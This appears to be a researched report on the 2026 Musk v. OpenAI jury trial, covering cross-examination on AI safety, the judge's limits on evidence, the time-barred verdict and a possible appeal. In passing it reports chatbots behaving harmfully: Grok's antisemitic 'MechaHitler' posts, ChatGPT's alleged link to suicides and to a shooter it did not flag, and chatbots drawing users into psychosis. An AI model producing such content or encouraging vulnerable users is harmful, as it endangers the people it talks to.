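William Savitt began his questioning for OpenAI the same week. He tried to show that Musk worried more about AI whenever someone else was in charge, and he asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety work. He did not try to persuade the jury that AI was harmless.

Musk answered that a company seeking a profit could not be safe. Savitt asked whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Tom's Guide's *'I was a fool'* treated the exchange as a gaffe.

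The word itself matters little because Savitt had not used the usual term, though xAI publishes its own "model cards" and Musk might have guessed what he meant. It matters more that Musk had told a jury OpenAI could not be safe and then pointed to none of its tests. He was judging the company entirely by its legal form, which xAI shares.

Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports an exchange between Savitt and Musk on 29 April. Musk said that running an AI company for profit brought "some safety risk". Savitt asked whether that was also true of xAI, and Musk agreed that it was.

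That answer was honest and consistent with his deposition, since two companies can face the same temptation and one can resist it better, which is roughly what he had claimed for xAI in September. But he is not reported to have repeated that claim to the jury. He said instead that he had never objected to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". This position fits his legal claims well, but by taking it he gives up most of the safety argument, because his complaint is now that OpenAI was unfair to the people who funded it.

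Musk's position on capped profits weakened the argument further. He said several times that he accepted a for-profit arm whose investors could earn only a limited return. When Savitt pressed him on Thursday, Ortutay reported, Musk said it "depends on how high the cap is" and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit. If some profit is compatible with safety, the danger depends on how much profit is allowed, and Musk did not say at what level it begins.

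Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who kept The Verge's running log from the courtroom, wrote that Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted on X about AI regulation. Musk could not say off the top of his head. He could have cited his August 2024 post supporting SB 1047, California's bill on advanced AI. Savitt then asked whether Musk had raised AI safety with the current president, and brought up a Colorado law that Musk and xAI had been fighting, which targets discrimination by algorithms.

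Savitt also began to ask about Grok itself but soon moved on, Lopatto and Robertson noted. He only hinted at Grok's scandals, by asking whether racist or sexist training material could affect an AI system. Musk answered that reading such things does not make you racist or sexist, which is true of many people but is little guide to Grok, whose antisemitic posts xAI had apologised for the summer before. Musk's testimony also touched on the use of ChatGPT to train Grok, according to the headline of *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot*, though that has little to do with safety. He declined to answer questions about SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI and was preparing to sell shares. The jury therefore learned less about xAI than the March order would have allowed.

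### Tumbler Ridge and "MechaHitler"

The judge stopped Savitt's questions about profit and safety on Wednesday 29 April. After the jurors went home, the lawyers argued about how far he could pursue that line of questioning.

Musk told the jury that profit makes AI companies unsafe, which might have allowed OpenAI's lawyers to raise xAI's own safety record. That could have included Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025. Musk's lawyers, in turn, proposed to ask about ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, earlier in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *On the stand, Elon Musk can’t escape his own tweets*, the killer had had long conversations with the chatbot beforehand, and Altman had apologised to the town because OpenAI had not flagged the person.

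Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that she did not want to hear about scandals caused by AI models, but that they could discuss both companies' approaches to safety. Because Musk himself had contrasted for-profit and nonprofit motives, OpenAI could ask a limited set of questions about them. This disappointed Lopatto, who had been looking forward to hearing about MechaHitler in open court.

The bargain was fair, because if the judge had admitted evidence about Tumbler Ridge, she could hardly have excluded Grok's record, and the jury would have spent days on the worst incidents involving two chatbots in a case about donations. Each side gave up evidence that might have helped it. Admitting both would probably have hurt xAI more, because Grok's posts and images are easier to prove than a chatbot's part in a shooting.

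Under the distinction she drew, lawyers could have asked about Musk's deposition claim that xAI puts safety first, because it concerns a company's approach. But the deaths he attributed to ChatGPT, and his claim that Grok had caused none, were the kind of subject she had just excluded.

### "We all could die"

On Thursday morning, again before the jurors came in, Molo tried to persuade the judge to allow the testimony about catastrophe that she had excluded in March. "We aren't going to get into issues of catastrophe or extinction," the judge said, according to Lopatto and Robertson. Molo told her it was "more than a little ironic" to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. She replied that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible".

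Molo persisted. "This is a real risk, we all could die," he said, and he called Russell the world's foremost expert. The judge found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field, and she suspected that many people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She said it didn't matter, because the trial would not go into any of this.

The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and said it was not about whether AI had damaged humanity either. She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Another judge in the same federal district already had a smaller case of that kind, the suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death.

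Molo had a point about consistency. The judge had let Musk tell the jury that AI could kill everyone, and jurors might reasonably have wondered whether any scientist agreed. Her phrase about risks she had "found credible" also went further than her March order, which objected to borrowed numbers and their effect on jurors but did not decide whether the danger was real. But the judge had the stronger legal argument, because Musk's claims did not depend on whether AI might destroy humanity. It was enough for him to show that the founders had believed it might and had chosen a charity for that reason, and he could testify to that himself.

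Safety came up again when the jury returned. According to the headline of Miller (2026), *Musk faces tough questions from OpenAI, Microsoft over AI safety*, lawyers for both companies pressed him on it that day. Savitt also asked him about the pause letter that week. On Thursday, Savitt had Musk confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit. Musk said he believed they were all "socially beneficial". Savitt then asked why he had founded no nonprofit since 2018. Musk answered that he thought OpenAI was one, "but they stole it", Ortutay reported.

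It is a good line, but it doesn't explain why Musk made xAI a business. Savitt had turned the safety argument against him without having to discuss the harm Grok had done.

### What Russell and McCauley told the jury

Russell took the stand on Monday 4 May, at $5,000 an hour. His task, according to *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, was to give the jury some background on AI and establish that it is dangerous enough to worry about. (He was Musk's only expert on AI, as the corrected title, *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026), says. Musk also called a law professor, David Schizer, on nonprofits.)

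Russell told jurors about AI risks including racial and gender discrimination, job losses and misinformation. He also described people who become emotionally attached to chatbots and spiral into psychosis, which is the closest the reported testimony comes to the subject of Musk's remark. In Ortutay and O'Brien's account, Russell spoke of "some AI chatbot users" in general and did not blame ChatGPT for anyone's death. A juror who followed the news could have connected this testimony to ChatGPT, but could as easily have thought of another company's product.

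His main theme was the race between companies. He said the first to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would keep growing. He thought this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

The evidence helped Musk because it explained why a business might cut corners. It also helped OpenAI, because if the winner takes everything, a charity that can't afford enough computing power will lose to Google. OpenAI's founders gave much the same reason for seeking investors. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) judged that Russell had given Musk's side its clearest technical warning but had not answered the central legal question. He could not have answered it, because he did not know what Musk and Altman had promised each other.

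Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified more specifically that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department had said a launch in India did not need review by an internal safety board. She also said his dishonesty had caused a crisis at the company every few months. Her testimony fit within what the judge had allowed, because it concerned how OpenAI made safety decisions and did not require proof that a product had hurt people. It supports Musk's picture of OpenAI far better than his own answers about safety cards did. However, McCauley was not neutral, since she had voted to remove Altman in 2023.

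OpenAI's witnesses answered mostly by talking about the mission. Brockman said the mission had always been his first goal, and that Musk was the one who had wanted sole control. The company has also maintained that Musk did not prioritize safety while he was there, according to *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot*.

The wider argument continued outside the courtroom. Protesters who disliked both Musk and Altman regularly appeared at the courthouse, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted mental health among the unresolved questions surrounding the trial.

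### Did the remark reach the jury?

The jury probably did not hear Musk's claim that ChatGPT, unlike Grok, had led to suicides. Savitt used Musk's deposition several times during the cross-examination. Lopatto and Robertson noted that he drew on it about the mistaken $100 million figure, the term sheet Musk had not read closely, and talks about merging Tesla with OpenAI, but they recorded nothing about suicides. Axios pointed out that week that nobody had yet mentioned Grok's racist posts or sexual images.

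A reporter's log may leave out things that a transcript would include. But a video of Musk saying that people had killed themselves because of ChatGPT would have been startling enough that the journalists in the courtroom would very likely have reported it. After Wednesday evening's ruling, a lawyer would also have had to persuade the judge to allow the video.

Neither side had much reason to ask the judge to admit Musk's deposition remark. The hearsay rule was an obstacle for Musk's lawyers. OpenAI's lawyers could have used the remark against him only by reminding the nine jurors that bereaved families were suing OpenAI. Their best opportunity would have come if Musk had testified that xAI was the safer company, because they could then have asked to impeach him with Grok's record. But he told the jury that xAI had the same problem as everyone else, so they had no such claim to contradict.

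## How did the case end, and did the safety argument matter?

Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the safety argument played no visible part in the result. The jury of six women and three men heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. In less than two hours, they unanimously found that the statute of limitations barred both of his claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, so they did not decide whether he was right about the company.

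### What the jurors decided and what they skipped

Judge Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing the remedies phase without the jurors when their verdict came in. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted. Wazzan had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

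The judge immediately adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, so she was "prepared to dismiss it on the spot".

The verdict form had eight questions, and the jurors answered two. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, explains that jurors who found both claims late had to skip everything else. They therefore left these questions open:

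- Did Musk's donations create a charitable trust, and did OpenAI break it?
- Did OpenAI and its leaders unjustly enrich themselves?
- Did Microsoft knowingly help with a breach?
- Should Musk's own delay or conduct have defeated his claims anyway?

The last question covers two defences, laches and "unclean hands". Laches applies when a plaintiff waits unreasonably long to sue and the delay harms the defendant. Unclean hands applies when the plaintiff has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI's lawyers based the unclean hands defence on Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI employees for a rival AI business, not on anything Grok had done.

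The Daily Journal also reported that the jury found for Microsoft on the deadline question, but according to Chakraborty's description of the verdict form, the jurors never reached it. The judge herself dismissed the claim against Microsoft because it could not proceed without the main claim against OpenAI.

### The deadlines

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft on 14 November. The cut-offs are counted back from those dates. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* describes the limits in the judge's 17 pages of jury instructions.

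| Claim | Against | Limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

FindLaw gives the same limits for the two claims against OpenAI, but MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026), a short summary of the verdict form, gives August 2021 as the cutoff for both. The two-year limit for unjust enrichment has better support. The discrepancy hardly matters, because anyone who knew enough to sue by August 2021 would also have known enough by August 2022.

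A claim was late if Musk knew, or should have known, before the cut-off that he could bring it. He should have known if he had facts that would have made a reasonable person suspicious and could have learned the rest by investigating. The jurors did not have to find that he had understood what OpenAI was doing, or that he lied about when he understood it. FindLaw therefore overstates the verdict when it says the jury concluded he was aware of the change before 2021.

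OpenAI's lawyers had evidence that Musk had stopped his quarterly payments in 2017 and had received the term sheet for the for-profit arm, and he conceded that he knew about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. The most damaging evidence was his September 2020 post that OpenAI seemed "the opposite of open" and was "essentially captured by Microsoft". A three-year limit counted from that post would have expired in September 2023, eleven months before he sued. Even the state case he filed in February 2024 and later withdrew would have been five months late.

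Musk testified in response that capped profits did not violate the nonprofit's goal, and that Altman had answered the 2020 post with a text saying OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that the Microsoft deals of 2019 and 2021 had given Musk nothing to sue over, but that the 2023 deal was a "horse of a different color". It gave Microsoft more of OpenAI's technology and profits and, according to Musk, removed the caps on investors' returns. Reports of the trial date his realisation to late 2022 or 2023, and either date would have made his suit timely.

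Someone who raises a concern and gets a reassuring reply may reasonably wait. The judge took this argument seriously enough to refuse twice before trial to dismiss the case on timing. But to accept it, the jurors would have had to believe that Musk, who publicly called OpenAI "captured" in 2020, still had no reason to look into it eleven months later. His case on the merits also made this harder to believe, because the longer and more blatant the betrayal his lawyers described, the more chances he would have had to notice it.

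The defendants had the opposite problem, because they argued both that Musk should have discovered any wrongdoing years earlier and that there was none. A defendant may argue both, but doing so in front of a jury takes some care.

### Why ChatGPT's record could not help him

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after all three cut-offs. xAI was founded in 2023, and Adam Raine died in April 2025. Harm caused by either chatbot therefore could not show what Musk knew, or should have known, in August 2021.

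Earlier evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety would have been relevant to the deadline, but it would probably have hurt Musk by giving him a reason to investigate sooner. His lawyers tried once to connect safety with timing, using a departing OpenAI executive's May 2024 posts, but the judge excluded the posts as hearsay.

Some jurors sent in questions about safety during the trial, but the judge refused to let the lawyers answer them, according to Law360. Even a juror who thought ChatGPT was dangerous had to answer a question about dates first.

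### If Musk had sued in time

Safety might have been relevant to the charitable trust claim. Neither of the terms Musk said he had attached to his gifts concerned safety, but at the trial his side described the purpose of his money as the safe development of open-source AI for the benefit of humanity. They had supporting messages in which Altman wrote to Musk about a nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely, and Musk told Altman that governance was "critical".

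If the jurors had accepted safety as part of the trust's purpose, neglecting it could have counted as a breach. But including safety also made the claim easier to attack, because a charitable trust needs a specific purpose and "safe AI for humanity" describes nearly everything OpenAI was founded to do. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's money was general support.

The breach Musk's lawyers alleged was also mainly financial. They pointed to the 2023 Microsoft deal, Brockman's $30 billion stake and Sutskever's $7 billion stake, and OpenAI's business with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. None of these allegations depends on how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager. Whether Grok answers better is even less relevant, because a competitor's record cannot change what OpenAI owed its donors.

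The safety question closest to Musk's claim was whether the charity could still stop the business from releasing something dangerous. The charity controls the business on paper, but Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* points out that the two boards have the same members except for one person, and calls the chance of the charity overruling the business "only a theoretical possibility". This supports Musk's argument about profit better than a count of deaths would have. OpenAI's lawyers stressed that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, which is a good answer to the charge of stealing a charity but not to the worry about control, since a rich charity can still be unwilling to overrule the business.

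### Whom to believe

In closing arguments on 14 May, both sides told the jurors that the case came down to honesty. Molo attacked Altman's honesty, arguing that the defence could succeed only if the jurors trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said the documents and every other important witness supported Altman. Russell Cohen, for Microsoft, argued that the dispute essentially did not involve his client.

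Both main closing arguments were overstated. OpenAI could win even if no one trusted Altman, because Musk's post and the 2019 public announcement of its for-profit arm might be enough to show that he sued too late. Some documents did support Musk, including several of the founders' emails and Brockman's private notes.

Molo's attack was also in tension with Musk's explanation for the delay. Musk needed the jurors to believe that he had reasonably relied on the reassurances of a man his lawyer was calling a liar. Both could be true, since people do trust liars, but Musk's 2020 post suggested that he had little trust left by then.

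Safety could have affected the outcome through Musk's credibility. Jurors had heard him say that profit makes AI unsafe, though he ran a for-profit laboratory himself. It also came out at trial that he had called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting, after the researcher warned him that a race for AGI could be unsafe. Jurors who doubted his sincerity about safety might also have doubted his account of when he realised OpenAI had changed. Tasha McCauley's testimony about the internal safety board also gave them a reason to doubt Altman.

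There is no way to tell whether any of this made a difference. None of the jurors had spoken about their reasoning when *Elon Musk said Sam Altman 'stole' a non-profit* (2026) appeared after the verdict, and a quick decision is just what one would expect if they had found the 2020 post conclusive. (Reporters at Bay City News gave Grok and ChatGPT the jury instructions and their own coverage, and asked both to fill in the form. Grok ruled against Musk on everything, while ChatGPT ruled for him.)

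### "A calendar technicality"

Musk was right that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, only on what he called a "calendar technicality". He also said the one open question was "WHEN" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the jury had not decided whether they had stolen one.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that the decision was "substantive". He said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims so he could use them as a weapon against a competitor, and that his accounts were "stories, not facts". The jurors made no such findings; they ticked two boxes about dates on a form that had no question about Musk's motives.

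Still, "technicality" understates the importance of the rule against late lawsuits. *Elon Musk said Sam Altman 'stole' a non-profit* explains that people make decisions and spend money believing that what they are doing is allowed, and that righting a wrong late may cost more than the wrong itself. That reasoning fits this case well, because between 2019 and 2024 OpenAI took billions from investors and hired staff based on a structure that Musk later asked a court to undo.

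### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, saying the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities". A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, so it is unclear what precedent he meant, though a loss on appeal might set one.

He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The accusation is weak, because she could have ended the case on timing grounds before the trial and chose not to, and Ruwitch quoted her as saying she had "always said" she would accept the jury's verdict.

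According to Fortune, the judge suggested that Musk would have a hard time winning an appeal because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeals courts correct mistakes of law but seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought that successful appeals of such rulings were very rare.

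The advisory jury complicates Musk's appeal. Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's decision rather than the jury's. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to set out her own findings of fact and conclusions of law, but Gonzalez Rogers promised only a brief written ruling. If it doesn't explain enough, Musk's lawyers may be able to challenge it.

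They could also argue that Altman's reassurances should have excused the delay. In *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, Subburam (2026) used an AI-assisted process to draft motions for both sides and found both strong, though this may reflect the drafting process more than Musk's chances.

Musk may also have to wait to appeal, because a party normally cannot do so until the trial court has dealt with every claim. The trial covered only three of his dozens of claims. The judge had postponed others, and in August 2025 she had allowed OpenAI to proceed with counterclaims that accuse him of harassment and of making a sham bid for the company. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal before the whole case is finished.

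As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a notice of appeal, a post-trial motion or a written judgment in the case. Musk may still appeal, because the time to do so generally starts to run only when the court enters an appealable judgment. His company xAI filed a notice of appeal against OpenAI in July, but that was in a separate case about trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).
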